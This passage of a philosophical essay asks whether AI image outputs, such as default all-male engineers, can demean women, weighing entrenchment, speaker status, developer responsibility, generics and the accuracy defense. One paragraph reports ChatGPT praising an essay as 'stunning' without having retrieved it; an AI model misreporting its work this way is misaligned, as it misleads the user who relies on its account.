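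Some of what they say suggests that entrenchment follows by definition. They define stereotyping and demeaning as acts whose effects include entrenchment, and they say that producing representations that involve a harmful hierarchy entrenches it. But if every stereotyping output entrenches a hierarchy by definition, entrenchment is not a causal effect, and saying that it occurred only repeats that the output was stereotyped, without explaining what was bad about it.

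If entrenchment is instead a causal effect, the output has to make the hierarchy firmer than it would otherwise have been. Showing this requires evidence, and it can't happen in a case where the output changes nothing. Corvi and colleagues say that perlocutionary effects are not always predictable from an utterance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that entrenchment accompanies every stereotyping output. They also say that outputs can have the perlocutionary effect of making people less able to take part in public debate, and conclude that researchers can't measure this effect from outputs alone and would probably have to study people's behavior over time. The same should be true of entrenchment if it is a causal effect.

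Perhaps they mean something in between, that a hierarchy is partly made of depictions, so each new one adds to it as a brick adds to a wall. This would be a version of the constitutive claim, although "perlocutionary" would then be the wrong word. But Corvi and colleagues define a social hierarchy as an arrangement that gives some people more power, status, resources and opportunities than others, and a picture that the economist deletes doesn't change who has any of these. They also hold that what an output means depends on how a human interprets it, so it is unclear how an output could entrench anything before someone has looked at it.

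Corvi and colleagues' definitions also don't fit the engineer pictures very well. They wrote the definitions for language, though they expect the framework could be adapted to images. A picture of one man at a desk doesn't present engineers as all alike. A hundred such pictures might, but they look for stereotyping in particular outputs and set aside approaches based on how outputs are distributed.

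### Status as such and the perpetuation of low status

*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) argues that researchers should stop treating accuracy as the standard for depictions of social groups and ask instead whether a depiction is just. Its main standard is the political theorist Nancy Fraser's principle of participatory parity, which requires social arrangements that let all adults deal with one another as peers. People must have enough material resources to take part as equals, and institutionalized norms must not systematically devalue some kinds of people. The first condition can be met without the second, as in Fraser's example of a Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop for him.

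Engelmann and Susser make three objections to accuracy. The first is that accurate depictions can reinforce a group's low status. They cite research by Safiya Noble on image searches, in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. These proportions roughly matched the US workforce, but Engelmann and Susser say the results arguably reinforced associations that relegate women to a lower social and economic position. They suggest there is a case for showing more women doctors than the statistics warrant, but acknowledge reasonable arguments against it.

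Their second objection is that someone has to decide what counts as an accurate depiction of a group. Developers can consult the group's members, but they may still control whom they consult and whether the answers change anything. The third is that many groups have no fixed boundaries, and their members disagree about what defines them. A developer who averages people's judgments into a single target for training a model hides those disagreements.

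These last two objections are strong when someone asks for a picture of a traditional wedding. They matter less for an occupation that is 20 percent women, because labor statistics provide a reference point, though an imperfect one. The first objection is therefore the main one against the accuracy defense.

Engelmann and Susser draw on two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first concerns status itself. In Fraser's example, a law that excludes same-sex couples from marriage gives them a lesser status by excluding them, whether or not it also makes anyone think less of them. The second idea is that depictions perpetuate low status. Engelmann and Susser apply this second idea to Noble's searches, which they describe as reinforcing associations, and to accurate depictions generally, which they say can help perpetuate unjust social realities. For inaccurate depictions, too, they look for a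 reasonable showing that the output impedes a group's equal participation.

Reinforcing, perpetuating and impeding are all causal. If Noble's search results had influenced nobody, they would not have reinforced anything. Engelmann and Susser therefore reject step 2 of the accuracy defense for the same reason an effects-only theorist would, and they need the same missing evidence about how outputs affect people.

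Fraser's idea of an institutionalized norm could still apply to AI in some cases. Suppose a hospital fills its staff directory with generated portraits, and the software draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman. The hospital would be officially presenting its women doctors as men. Those women could object to how the directory portrays them without having to show that patients trusted them less.

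### Whether one output is enough

A single act can itself lower someone's status when a rule or institution gives it that force, as with the legislator's vote. The director's announcement in *Feryn* may be another example, if it settled whom the company would consider. A generated picture doesn't have this force on its own, whether it is shown privately or publicly. The billboard is easier to see than the economist's picture, but it has no more authority over women engineers.

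It is more plausible that a pattern of depictions can itself lower people's standing. If a country's coins, schoolbooks and street signs showed only men, that pattern would seem to be part of women's lower standing there, as well as a possible cause of it. Each picture might then contribute to that lower standing as a vote contributes to a landslide, which is made up of votes even though no single one decides the result.

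An election has a rule for counting votes, though, and there is no similar rule for adding up a million pictures of male engineers that a million people looked at separately and deleted. The coins and schoolbooks differ from those pictures because they are official and people know that everyone else sees them and takes them as normal. So a pattern of outputs could be part of a group's low standing only if people or institutions already treated those outputs as a standard. Even then, one more picture wouldn't lower anyone's standing, and a critic would have to say that it wrongs women by belonging to the pattern. The economist's picture doesn't clearly belong to such a pattern, since no one else saw it and she didn't treat it as a standard for anything.

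## Whether an AI output says anything, and who says it

A skeptic can object to every account that relies on what a picture expresses, because a message needs somebody to convey it. An image generator computes pixels from a request and from patterns in its training data, without thinking anything about women or engineers. If this means that nobody conveys a message, then nobody has said anything demeaning, and people can complain only about the picture's effects.

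The effects-only theorist can ignore this objection, since a falling branch hurts people without sending them a message. Anyone who holds one of the other accounts needs an answer to it. The speaker might be the model itself, or the developer or user speaking through it. A picture might also carry a message that nobody sends.

### The model as speaker

Philosophers have mostly debated whether chatbots can assert things, meaning present them as true. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn 2025) sets two requirements. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think a language model straight from its initial training fails the first requirement, because it has only learned to continue text in likely ways. They think a model trained further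 for correctness may meet the first requirement but still fails the second.

The sanction Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is a loss of credibility. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that this involves three conditions: people keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Chatbots arguably meet the first two, since users notice how reliable they are and developers train them on human ratings. To show why the third matters, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself once enough people have pressed a button to report wrong readings. It meets the first two conditions, but it doesn't assert anything, and nobody can punish it because nothing is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think current chatbots are different. Having interests would probably require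 being conscious, or at least caring about something.

Williams and Bayne think this makes chatbots partial speakers. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may not fully understand the word or know what her listener believes, and she has no reputation for honesty to protect, but she is doing something close to asserting, which they call proto-assertion. Chatbots qualify for different reasons. They defend their claims when users challenge them and often retract mistakes, and researchers have found internal states in some models that track whether a statement is true. In one experiment, altering those states made the models treat false statements as true.

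Even if this is right, it doesn't make a chatbot answerable for what it outputs. A toddler who repeats a slur she overheard has probably not wronged anybody, and her parents are the ones who apologize.

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), rejects even partial speech. His argument has four steps:

1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
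2. Understanding beliefs and other mental states requires a causal theory of how they work, such as the theory that beliefs and desires together cause actions. So language models don't understand mental states.
3. To assert something is to intend to cause a belief in a listener, partly by getting the listener to recognize that intention. So asserting requires understanding mental states.
4. Therefore language models can't assert anything, and Tiehen thinks the same goes for other speech acts.

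The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. In the month after the local church prayed for rain, the chance of rain on any one day was 71 percent higher than at other times. The economists who studied the records credit the pattern of droughts, not the prayers. Droughts led people to pray, and droughts in that region also tended to end in rain. But the correlation by itself fits either explanation. Pearl holds that a system can't choose between them unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and standard language models start with none.

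Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial, and that models do fairly well on tests that involve reasoning about other people's beliefs. He replies that the models get their answers by a different mechanism from the one people use. A more basic doubt about the first step is that Pearl's point about correlations may not extend to language models. Their training text includes explanations, reports of experiments and arguments about what causes what, not just a table of prayers and rainfall. The third step is also demanding. Williams and Bayne note that children under three may not be able to think about other people's mental states in this way, and they don't think proto-assertion requires it.

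Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a moral argument that language models can't assert things. A cooperative speaker respects her listener, meaning she is disposed to give the listener's conversational goals proper weight and to act accordingly. Almotahari argues that we owe respect to anyone who respects us in a joint project. We don't owe respect to today's language models, so they don't respect us and can't assert things the way cooperative speakers do.

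Someone who thinks we do owe models respect will reject the argument. But if the argument is sound, it also makes it harder to accuse a model of disrespect. Disrespect, in Eidelson's sense, is a failure to give people's interests their due weight, and something that can't weigh interests, such as a printer that jams on a woman's report, doesn't fail in that way.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people talk to chatbots as if they were speakers because they are playing a game of make-believe. On his view, the outputs are literally meaningless, but in the game a character says them. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger in a play whatever the farmer who grew it intended, and a chatbot's text can serve as speech in the same way. People can also learn real facts from such games, as when someone says a town is on the arch of the Italian boot.

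Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's view makes a chatbot just a more engaging calculator, when it is much closer to a human speaker. But the view makes less difference to whether outputs can demean people than it seems to. Even if chatbots are props in a make-believe, a critic can still complain about whoever stages it. Audiences don't usually blame anyone for a villain's lines, but they may object to the play. A blackface show can demean Black people even though everything in it is make-believe.

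People can also express things without asserting them, as with a sneer or some insults. But a model may be no more able to perform other speech acts than to assert. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because a real apology requires an agent with capacities that chatbots lack. So if a user complains about a demeaning picture and the model outputs "I'm sorry", nobody has yet made amends.

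The argument that chatbots are proto-asserters doesn't apply to image generators, because they don't defend their pictures or take them back. Whether a generator's pictures have a descriptive function depends on the request, since the same generator may draw an engineer for a textbook and a dragon for a birthday card. The accuracy defense treats the picture of the engineer as a description, but someone who uses that defense can still deny that the model says anything, because something can be accurate without making assertions, as a thermometer can.

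Showing that the model speaks would not help the critic much. On Hellman's theory, a speaker demeans people only from a position of power, and an image generator can't fire or jail anyone. On DiFranco and Morgan's theory, the speaker has to endorse a derogatory attitude, and a chatbot that could assert facts might still be unable to hold women in contempt.

### The developer as speaker

A developer is usually a company, so anyone who says the developer speaks through the model has to explain how a company can have an attitude to express. Anderson and Pildes adopt the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's view that a group has a state of mind if its members are jointly committed to expressing it as a body. A court can express the belief that a defendant is innocent even if every judge privately thinks he is guilty. Similarly, a company might express indifference to women that none of its employees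 feels.

Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, argues that this explanation contradicts the rest of Anderson and Pildes's theory. In Gilbert's fuller statement, members of a group accept something together only if each has openly shown willingness to accept it and everyone knows this. A group therefore can't hold a view without being aware of it. But Anderson and Pildes also say an act can have a public meaning the agents haven't noticed. They describe expression as bringing a state of mind into the open, so it seems the state has to exist first.

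They could avoid the contradiction by saying that a group can express an attitude it doesn't have, as an insincere compliment expresses admiration. Blackburn thinks this answer doesn't fit the court cases they want to explain, because judges in those cases look for the purpose that actually governed a decision. A critic of AI outputs, who isn't trying to explain court cases, could accept this answer. But then the message in a picture wouldn't be evidence of how the company thought about women, so the critic couldn't use it to show that the company disrespected them.

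Blackburn also doubts that a group's decision has one message. He describes three editors who will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly. Each thinks the paper fails a different test, so they all vote to reject it, although for each test, two of the three think it passes. If the paper is about Jacques Derrida, its author may say the journal has sent the message that work on Derrida is unimportant. But only one editor thinks that, and the author could equally well have picked either of the other two faults.

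Suppose an audit finds that a company's image generator never draws women as engineers, and three managers vote to keep the default. One thinks the fix would spoil other images, another distrusts the audit, and the third doesn't care how the model depicts women. A newspaper might report that the company is indifferent to women, but it would be attributing one manager's reason to the whole company.

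Blackburn therefore proposes a stricter test, which he calls Credibility. A group is committed to an attitude if there is no credible way to make sense of its open commitments without supposing that it has the attitude. Being the best explanation is not enough, because an explanation with a probability of 20 percent is better than eight others with 10 percent each, but is still probably wrong. For example, a club might bar everyone who lives south of a river, where the residents are Black, and admit people from the north, where they are white. The members may never have mentioned race, but if the river has nothing to do with the club's purposes, no explanation other than a racial attitude is credible.

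By this test, keeping a default after an audit has exposed it sometimes expresses indifference. Suppose the company accepts the audit's findings, could fix the default cheaply, and quickly fixed a similar fault that men had complained about. If it does nothing and gives no reason, indifference may be the only credible explanation. Other explanations are credible if a fix is difficult or tends to overcorrect, as may have happened with Gemini's profiles of software developers. Published rules for how a model should behave would be better evidence, since a company openly accepts them.

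The test supports the critic least when an audit finds that a model's outputs match the makeup of the workforce. A company that then changes nothing may believe the outputs are acceptable because they are accurate. It could be wrong about that without being indifferent to the people depicted.

Blackburn also suggests that failing to consider people can be enough to show them disrespect, which fits developers better. The teenagers who blare a car horn at night are probably just failing to consider their neighbors, rather than acting on any principle about them. He says much the same about the US immigration service of the time. Its unpublished rules and missed appointments might each have had a dull explanation, such as too few secretaries, but together they showed disregard for the people it dealt with. Few companies set out to demean women. More likely, nobody thought about how the model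 would depict them. On this approach, a company can be at fault even before an audit if it ought to have checked.

That "ought" still needs support. The teenagers fail their neighbors because people owe each other quiet at night, but the critic still has to show that a developer owes women any consideration in how a model depicts them. Blackburn also thinks that once we know which norm a group has broken, we don't need the idea of expressive harm. The norm may exist to prevent ordinary harm, and a court can enforce it without proof of harm in each case, just as the police can enforce a speed limit on an empty road. A critic could use this reasoning to condemn a developer in a no-effect case. But the rule would then be justified by the effects of outputs in general, as in Arneson's suggestion about harmless discrimination, and we could again doubt whether breaking it wrongs anyone in particular.

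### Whether the developer can answer for the model's words

Even if a company can have attitudes, it may not be the speaker of everything its model outputs. Williams and Bayne discuss a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. He makes the request, and she is his proxy. Williams and Bayne argue that nobody is in the father's position in an ordinary chatbot conversation, because no human decides what the chatbot will output next.

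Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, takes this objection further. A responsibility gap occurs when people would normally hold someone accountable but nobody is a suitable candidate. Philosophers have mostly discussed such gaps in connection with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, whose makers can't fully predict or control them. Löhr thinks the gap is clearer with speech, because someone who makes a promise or an assertion becomes accountable to the listener. He imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning from its owner. If it wrongly reports that the sun is shining, the owner can't reasonably resent Amazon, which neither chose nor foresaw that sentence. But it is hard to see how Alexa could be accountable either. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or accept that they don't speak, and he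 prefers to extend it.

Löhr's objection is less damaging to a complaint about stereotypes than to one about the weather. He accepts that companies will take responsibility for a chatbot's sexist or racist outputs, apologize, and probably update the system. A developer can't predict the next picture of an engineer, but it can run the same request 100 times and see whether any women appear. So a developer has more control over the pattern than over any single picture, and any message is probably in the pattern.

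A developer can be responsible for an output without having said it, though, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without having bitten anyone. Löhr's concession therefore shows that a developer may owe people an apology for a stereotyped default, but not that the developer has expressed anything about them. Hellman's theory requires such expression, because on her view demeaning people means expressing that they matter less. A disrespect account can instead find the fault in the decision to release the model or keep the default.

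### The user as speaker

Users are the easiest speakers to identify. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, and people can insult others by proxy just as easily. Aytekin (2025), in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, says that when someone uses a model to attack people with slurs, the user is insulting them through the AI and bears the responsibility. Aytekin also says that people can reasonably take offense at a slur nobody intended, as long as they direct their offense at the failures of data and design behind the output.

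How much a user says with an AI picture depends on what the user contributes. Someone who asks for a picture of an incompetent woman engineer supplies the contempt himself, while someone who asks for "an engineer" supplies nothing about gender. If she gets a picture of a man and publishes it, she adopts it as an editor adopts a stock photograph, but one such picture expresses very little about women. A textbook publisher that generates 100 engineers, sees that all of them are men and prints them anyway expresses more, because it knowingly publishes the pattern under its own name.

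An organization can also adopt outputs without looking at them. Williams and Bayne mention a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system writes, so it is a much better candidate for the speaker than a company offering a general-purpose chatbot. The hospital that lets software fill its staff directory with male doctors and female nurses would be in a similar position.

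Every account of the wrong can apply when the user is the speaker, because a user can hold women in contempt, and an employer or a hospital has power over the women it depicts. But much of the complaint then moves away from the developer. The developer is only partly like someone who sells pencils, because an AI model, unlike a pencil, determines whether the picture shows a man when the user hasn't specified. Treating the user as the speaker also doesn't cover the economist, who didn't ask for a man and never published the picture.

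### Meaning without a speaker

An output might mean something even if nobody is speaking. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that when Anthropic's chatbot Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They leave aside whether Claude means anything by it. In their view, words get their meaning from social conventions and the ordinary mechanisms of language production, and a system can produce meaningful words without having intentions.

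They point out that people who criticize chatbots already assume this when they accuse one of inventing a quotation, because the accusation makes sense only if the chatbot's text meant that somebody had written those words. In their main example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It called one "stunning" without having retrieved it. A word like that normally expresses the speaker's taste, so the sentence expressed admiration although nobody had admired the essay. By the same reasoning, the generated sentence "Women make hopeless engineers" could express contempt that nobody felt.

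The reasoning works less well for pictures, because fewer conventions fix what they mean. Kneeling is a conventional sign of submission, so a generated picture of Black citizens kneeling before white ones would have a fairly definite meaning whoever or whatever made it. No comparable convention fixes the meaning of a picture of a man at a drafting table.

Lin and Huang (2025), in *AI, Normality, and Oppressive Things*, borrow the idea of an oppressive thing, an object that fits in with an existing system of oppression, and apply it to AI. Their argument doesn't rely on language. They argue that AI systems can be oppressive through their content, performance or style, and they are especially interested in subtle cases such as a system's accent. A voice assistant that comes only in a dominant group's accent makes no statement about other accents, but it fits in with the practice of treating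 them as abnormal. Lin and Huang think such cases can be as troubling as openly demeaning content, even when the system also benefits the people it oppresses. They worry more when many services depend on the same systems, when the systems seem neutral, and as their use spreads.

A voice assistant could fit in with oppression without changing anyone's mind, because fitting in is not itself an effect. But Lin and Huang introduce the problem as one of unfair social impacts, which occur when AI systems influence how people understand different groups. Without that influence, it isn't clear that fitting in with oppression is enough to wrong anyone. A museum may display the original "Whites only" sign from a segregated drinking fountain. The sign's words still mean the same thing, but the museum doesn't demean anyone, because it uses the sign to show visitors what segregation was like.

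A slur can come from something that has no contempt to express. Suppose a parrot learned a slur from its previous owner. The word keeps its meaning when the parrot repeats it, and a passer-by might reasonably be upset, but the parrot feels no contempt. The previous owner may have, and a new owner who puts the cage in a shop window can also be at fault. The parrot's slur is at least evidence that somebody used to say it. Now suppose a program picks five letters at random. It will produce any particular five-letter slur about once in 12 million (26⁵) tries, and it is just as likely to produce any particular five-letter compliment, so the slur is not evidence of what anyone has said or felt.

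Like the parrot, a commercial image generator repeats patterns from what people have said and drawn. But its developer chose the training data, adjusted the outputs and offered it to the public. The developer could have made it draw differently, while the parrot's first owner had no such control over the parrot's brain.

If meaning depends only on convention, the parrot, the program and the product can all produce the same demeaning word, but they differ in whether anyone is responsible for it. Hellman's theory seems the best suited to messages without speakers because it ignores intentions, but it also requires a position of power, which a word doesn't have. Someone with power has to display the word, sell it or rely on it before it can demean anybody. The inheritance principle doesn't apply when nobody endorses the message. The constitutive claim applies only if people or institutions already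 treat the output as a standard, as they do with coins and schoolbooks.

The economist's picture came from a product, so somebody is responsible for the default that produced it. But the developer had set that default to match the real workforce, and it still has to be shown that a picture chosen that way could demean anyone.

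## Whether an accurate depiction can demean

When a developer calls its image model accurate, the claim is that a large enough set of its images matches the workforce. A single picture of a man at a drafting table can't be right or wrong about the share of women in his occupation. It shows one invented man, and some real workers look like him.

Few users do that. Suppose a user asks a mirroring model for four images of a worker in the occupation that is 20 percent women. The chance that all four show men is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, and a model that never draws women would give her the same result. The chance of seeing no women falls to about 11 percent with 10 images and about 1 percent with 20. An ordinary user therefore often can't tell the two models apart, though an auditor easily can.

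This is awkward for both sides because hardly anyone sees the long run of images that the developer defends or the pattern that the critic objects to.

### Samples and examples

A batch of images conveys different things depending on whether people take it as a sample of the workforce or as a set of examples. If they take it as a sample, a mirroring batch correctly conveys that about one worker in five is a woman, a likeliest-only batch wrongly conveys that none are, and a balancing batch wrongly conveys that half are.

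When the batches are used as examples, they show what kinds of people do a job. If five of the ten workers in a careers leaflet are women, most readers will take the leaflet to mean that both sexes do this work, which is true. They won't conclude that women hold half the jobs. So balancing outputs needn't mislead the leaflet's readers, though they do mislead an economist who wants to see the makeup of the workforce. Likeliest-only outputs mislead in both uses, because even as examples they suggest that only men do the job.

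### How a true generalization can mislead

An all-male batch resembles the sentence "Engineers are men". Linguists call this a generic, a sentence that generalizes about a group without a word like "all", "most" or "some". Whether people accept a generic depends little on percentages. In *Ideology, Generics, and Common Ground* (2010), the philosopher Sally Haslanger cites two examples from fellow philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie. People accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes do, but reject "Books are paperbacks", although more than 80 percent of books are.

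Haslanger accepts that women living under male dominance are more submissive than men. She still thinks we should deny the sentence "women are more submissive than men", because it conveys more than that fact. Philosophers call what a remark conveys without stating it "implicature". If a professor's letter of recommendation mostly praises a student's handwriting, readers will conclude that she has a low opinion of his philosophy. "Women have noses" is true but odd, because it suggests that something about women in particular explains their noses.

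On Haslanger's account, a generic normally implicates that members of the group are a certain way because of what they are. "Women are submissive" therefore suggests that women are submissive by nature, when the real explanation is the social relations in which they live. Unless somebody objects, this suggestion enters the common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take for granted. Context can cancel the suggestion, as when a feminist says "Women are oppressed" and nobody thinks she means that women are oppressed by nature.

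If Haslanger is right, a critic can answer the accuracy defense without rejecting step 2, the claim that a depiction is at fault only if it misrepresents. A depiction could match the statistics and still misrepresent the reason for them.

This argument works better for text than for pictures. Survey figures may support a chatbot's output that "Women prefer caring work", but the sentence will still suggest something about women's nature. Pictures have no words like "most" to separate a statistic from a generic claim. A batch that mirrors the real proportions is probably closer to "most", since it visibly includes women. The all-male batch is closer to the generic claim, but the accuracy defense doesn't apply to it.

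Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, offers a version that might extend to single images. She doubts that generics implicate anything about natures, because listeners can usually make sense of a speaker without assuming that the speaker has views about natures. They do have to assume that the speaker thinks the group is relevant. "People with tonsils are violent" would be a baffling remark unless tonsils had some connection with violence. But any mention of a group can suggest relevance in this way. A shopkeeper once told Saul that a friend of her friend was Asian and abusive to his wife. The remark was about only one man and may have been true, but mentioning that he was Asian suggested that being Asian had something to do with the abuse.

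The shopkeeper could have left out the man's ethnicity, but someone who draws a recognizable person has to show some apparent sex and skin color, so including these traits doesn't suggest that they matter. They start to look relevant when they are the same in every picture. A viewer who sees a hundred pictures of engineers, all of them men, wonders why there are no women, and one possible answer is that engineering is men's work. A batch with 20 women counts against that answer.

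Even if a picture carries such a suggestion, a slight on women's aptitude for engineering may not demean them by Hellman's standard. "Women are submissive" is more serious because it presents women as natural subordinates. Haslanger thinks it may even imply that women exist to be dominated. In a no-effect case, nobody starts taking anything new for granted, leaving only a misleading message that nobody accepts.

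### Norms that statistics can't support

Some generics don't depend on the facts. Leslie (2015) observes that someone can go on saying "Boys don't cry" after learning that boys cry as much as girls, because the sentence is about how boys should behave. The word "normal" can similarly mean either what is statistically probable or what meets a norm, as Haslanger (2015) points out in *The normal, the natural and the good*. In an occupation that is 80 percent men, a male worker is normal in the first sense, but it doesn't follow that he is what a worker ought to be.

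A depiction can express a norm too. Suppose a medical school prints a generated picture of a male surgeon on a poster with the caption "This is what a surgeon looks like". Even if most surgeons there are men, the poster presents a standard, which statistics can't justify. But that standard comes from the caption and the school. The economist's picture has no caption, and nobody presents it as an example to follow.

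### Choosing which truth to show

Developers usually have more than one true statistic to match. If women hold 20 percent of the jobs in an occupation but made up 40 percent of last year's recruits, a model that shows 20 women in 100 images matches the workforce, and one that shows 40 matches the recruits. Both are accurate, so a developer can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

A model can also match the share of women in a profession and still depict them badly. In a batch of 100 images, the 20 women might all be young and smiling at the camera while the 80 men study drawings. Each woman might look like someone who does the job, and an audit that counted only gender would find nothing wrong.

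Hellman thinks accuracy doesn't determine whether it is permissible to distinguish between people. She argues that a distinction can be inefficient and stupid without being wrong. For example, an employer who hires drivers for their neat handwriting is foolish but doesn't put anyone down. Her theory also implies that an accurate distinction can be wrong. Suppose a store's records correctly show that its Black customers steal more often than its white ones, and guards follow every Black customer around the store. The guards are publicly treating each of these customers as a suspect because of race, and this expresses the same thing whether or not the records are correct.

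The defender can reply that following people is a way of treating them and so needs a justification beyond accuracy, while a description only has to be accurate. But displaying a description is also an act. Suppose the town once forced its Black residents to kneel before white ones at a public ceremony, and the courthouse mural faithfully copies a photograph of it. Anyone who found the invented mural demeaning would probably find this one demeaning too, unless the court displayed it as a record of an injustice.

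The accurate mural is the best counterexample to step 2. If it demeans the people it depicts, it does so because it shows them kneeling and because the court has power over those who see it. A picture of a man at a drafting table has neither feature, so a critic can use the mural to refute the accuracy defense as a general principle without showing anything wrong with that picture.

### Basu on beliefs that wrong

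The philosopher Rima Basu argues that accuracy and good evidence don't excuse a belief, even an unspoken one. *Beliefs That Wrong* (Basu, 2018) discusses a character called Spencer, who makes something like the accuracy defense when he asks how his belief could be racist, or wrong anyone, if it reflects reality and the evidence justifies it.

Basu's main example in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* is a dinner after a philosophy conference, where most of the philosophers are white and most of the waiters aren't. Jim mistakes a fellow guest with brown skin for a waiter and asks her why his water hasn't come. He could say afterwards that he meant no harm and was only following the evidence, but Basu thinks this would be a poor apology. She thinks Jim viewed his colleague as something to predict, the way a scientist views a planet, when he owed it to her to relate to her as a person.

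She thinks people owe more of this care to members of marginalized groups, who depend more on how others see them. If someone at a Beyoncé concert mistakes a white man in the audience for staff, that wrongs him too, but less seriously, because so much else in his life confirms his view of himself.

Jim's belief was false, and he acted on it. Basu therefore adds the example of a racist hermit who finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev and concludes that he smells of curry. The belief is true, because Sanjeev has just been cooking curry, and Sanjeev will never hear of it. She thinks the hermit wrongs him anyway, much as a secret affair wrongs a partner who never finds out. The hermit has no good evidence for his belief, so she also considers Sherlock Holmes, who reasons carefully from what he sees and still offends nearly everyone he meets.

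None of these three cases involves a belief that is true, well supported and unspoken. Watson calls Holmes rude only after Holmes announces that Watson's figure gave away his fondness for custard tarts. If Holmes had kept this to himself, many people would say he had merely noticed something.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that beliefs in themselves can wrong anyone ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). They break the reasoning in a case like Jim's into four claims:

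1. Almost all the guests are white, and almost all the staff are not.
2. An arbitrarily chosen non-white person here is unlikely to be a guest.
3. This person is unlikely to be a guest.
4. This person is not a guest.

Enoch and Spectre see nothing wrong with believing the first two claims. Anyone who wants to change the situation described in the first has to believe it. The mistake is inferring the third, which requires assuming that the person is typical of the non-white people present. Observers rarely have grounds for that assumption, so Jim's belief was not well supported after all. Enoch and Spectre suggest that what seems immoral about such beliefs is often the racist attitude that made someone so quick to form them.

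Basu could answer that the evidence about an individual will sometimes be strong enough to justify the belief, and that the belief would still wrong her. Enoch and Spectre think this leads to incoherence. Someone who accepted a duty not to hold the belief would have to think, "The evidence clearly shows this, but on moral grounds I refuse to believe it", and it is doubtful that anyone can think that while being honest with herself. The view could also imply a moral reason not to accept it, however good the arguments for it, if accepting that beliefs can wrong people turned out to be politically harmful.

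Basu and Mark Schroeder have defended a more cautious view that avoids this. They hold that beliefs that wrong people always lack sufficient evidence too, partly because high moral stakes raise the amount of evidence a person needs. Enoch and Spectre object that this view covers too little. A recovering alcoholic comes home with wine on his sleeve that somebody else spilled. His partner doesn't conclude that he has been drinking, but her confidence that he has rises from 10 percent to 80. This will hurt him for much the same reason as full belief would, but a higher standard for full belief doesn't rule out her change in confidence.

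This last objection is probably the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what is psychologically possible. But neither side's position gives much support to a complaint about the economist's picture, because mirroring outputs convey at most a claim about a whole workforce, like the first in the list, while Basu's examples concern beliefs about particular people. Her view applies more directly when a woman mentions her job at a hospital and a chatbot treats her as a nurse, though she is a surgeon. That assumes a chatbot can have beliefs or its developer can be held responsible for the guess.

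### Census tables and news photographs

A defender can object that if accurate pictures demean people, so do census tables and news photographs. A table showing that women make up 20 percent of an occupation conveys the same fact as a batch of images that mirrors that share, and nobody thinks statisticians insult women by publishing it.

The table differs from a single image because it shows readers that women do the job. Its purpose also removes any suggestion about why the shares differ. Saul makes an exception for social scientists who report how groups compare, since the point of their work is to find out whether there is a connection. But both differences also hold for 100 mirroring outputs that an economist requests to see what the workforce looks like, so the critic should concede that those outputs demean nobody.

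The critic needn't concede that accurate figures never demean. If a segregated town painted each race's crime rate on its courthouse wall, the display could be demeaning even if the figures came straight from an official table. So it isn't absurd to say that a census table can demean, as long as the claim is about a particular use of the table.

An editor who prints a news photograph of an arrest can defend it by saying that the arrest happened, but no one can defend a generated picture of an arrest that way. This defense covers only the individual photograph. An editor who illustrated every article about theft with a photograph of a Black suspect would still have to explain the selection, even though each photograph was genuine.

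### Whether it is an insult to be a nurse

Another reply is that showing a woman as a nurse is insulting only if nursing is a lowly job. A critic who finds the picture demeaning may seem to share the low opinion of nurses that she should be criticizing.

This is right about a picture of a nurse alone, but it is less convincing when a picture shows who takes orders from whom, and accurate sampling will produce many such pictures. Suppose women are 40 percent of a country's doctors and 88 percent of its nurses, and a model asked for a doctor with a nurse picks the sex of each in proportion to those figures. It will show a male doctor with a female nurse 53 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.88) and a female doctor with a male nurse 5 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.12). The pictures will show men with authority over women 11 times as often as the reverse, even though the model matches the share of women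 in each occupation exactly.

Praise doesn't remove the problem either. Haslanger treats "Women are nurturing" like "Women are submissive" because both can suggest that women exist to serve a purpose. That suggestion is closer to ranking people than a remark about aptitude is, but a picture of a nurse at work would need a lot of context to convey it.

### Whether the injustice is only in the world

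The defender can accept the 11-to-1 figure and blame the hospitals for it. If women ought to have more authority in medicine, hospitals and medical schools should give it to them, and a picture that hid the imbalance would not help them.

Whether a picture of an injustice is itself unjust depends on how it presents the injustice. The same scene of segregation can appear in a newspaper that condemns it or on a cheerful postcard that celebrates it. To object to the doctor and the nurse, then, a critic has to find something that presents the arrangement as fitting or natural, and an uncaptioned picture that a model produces by default usually contains nothing of the kind. Engelmann and Susser's argument that accurate depictions can reinforce low status doesn't help the critic here, because it concerns effects. For ordinary occupations, the defender's reply mostly succeeds.

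### Occupation and criminality

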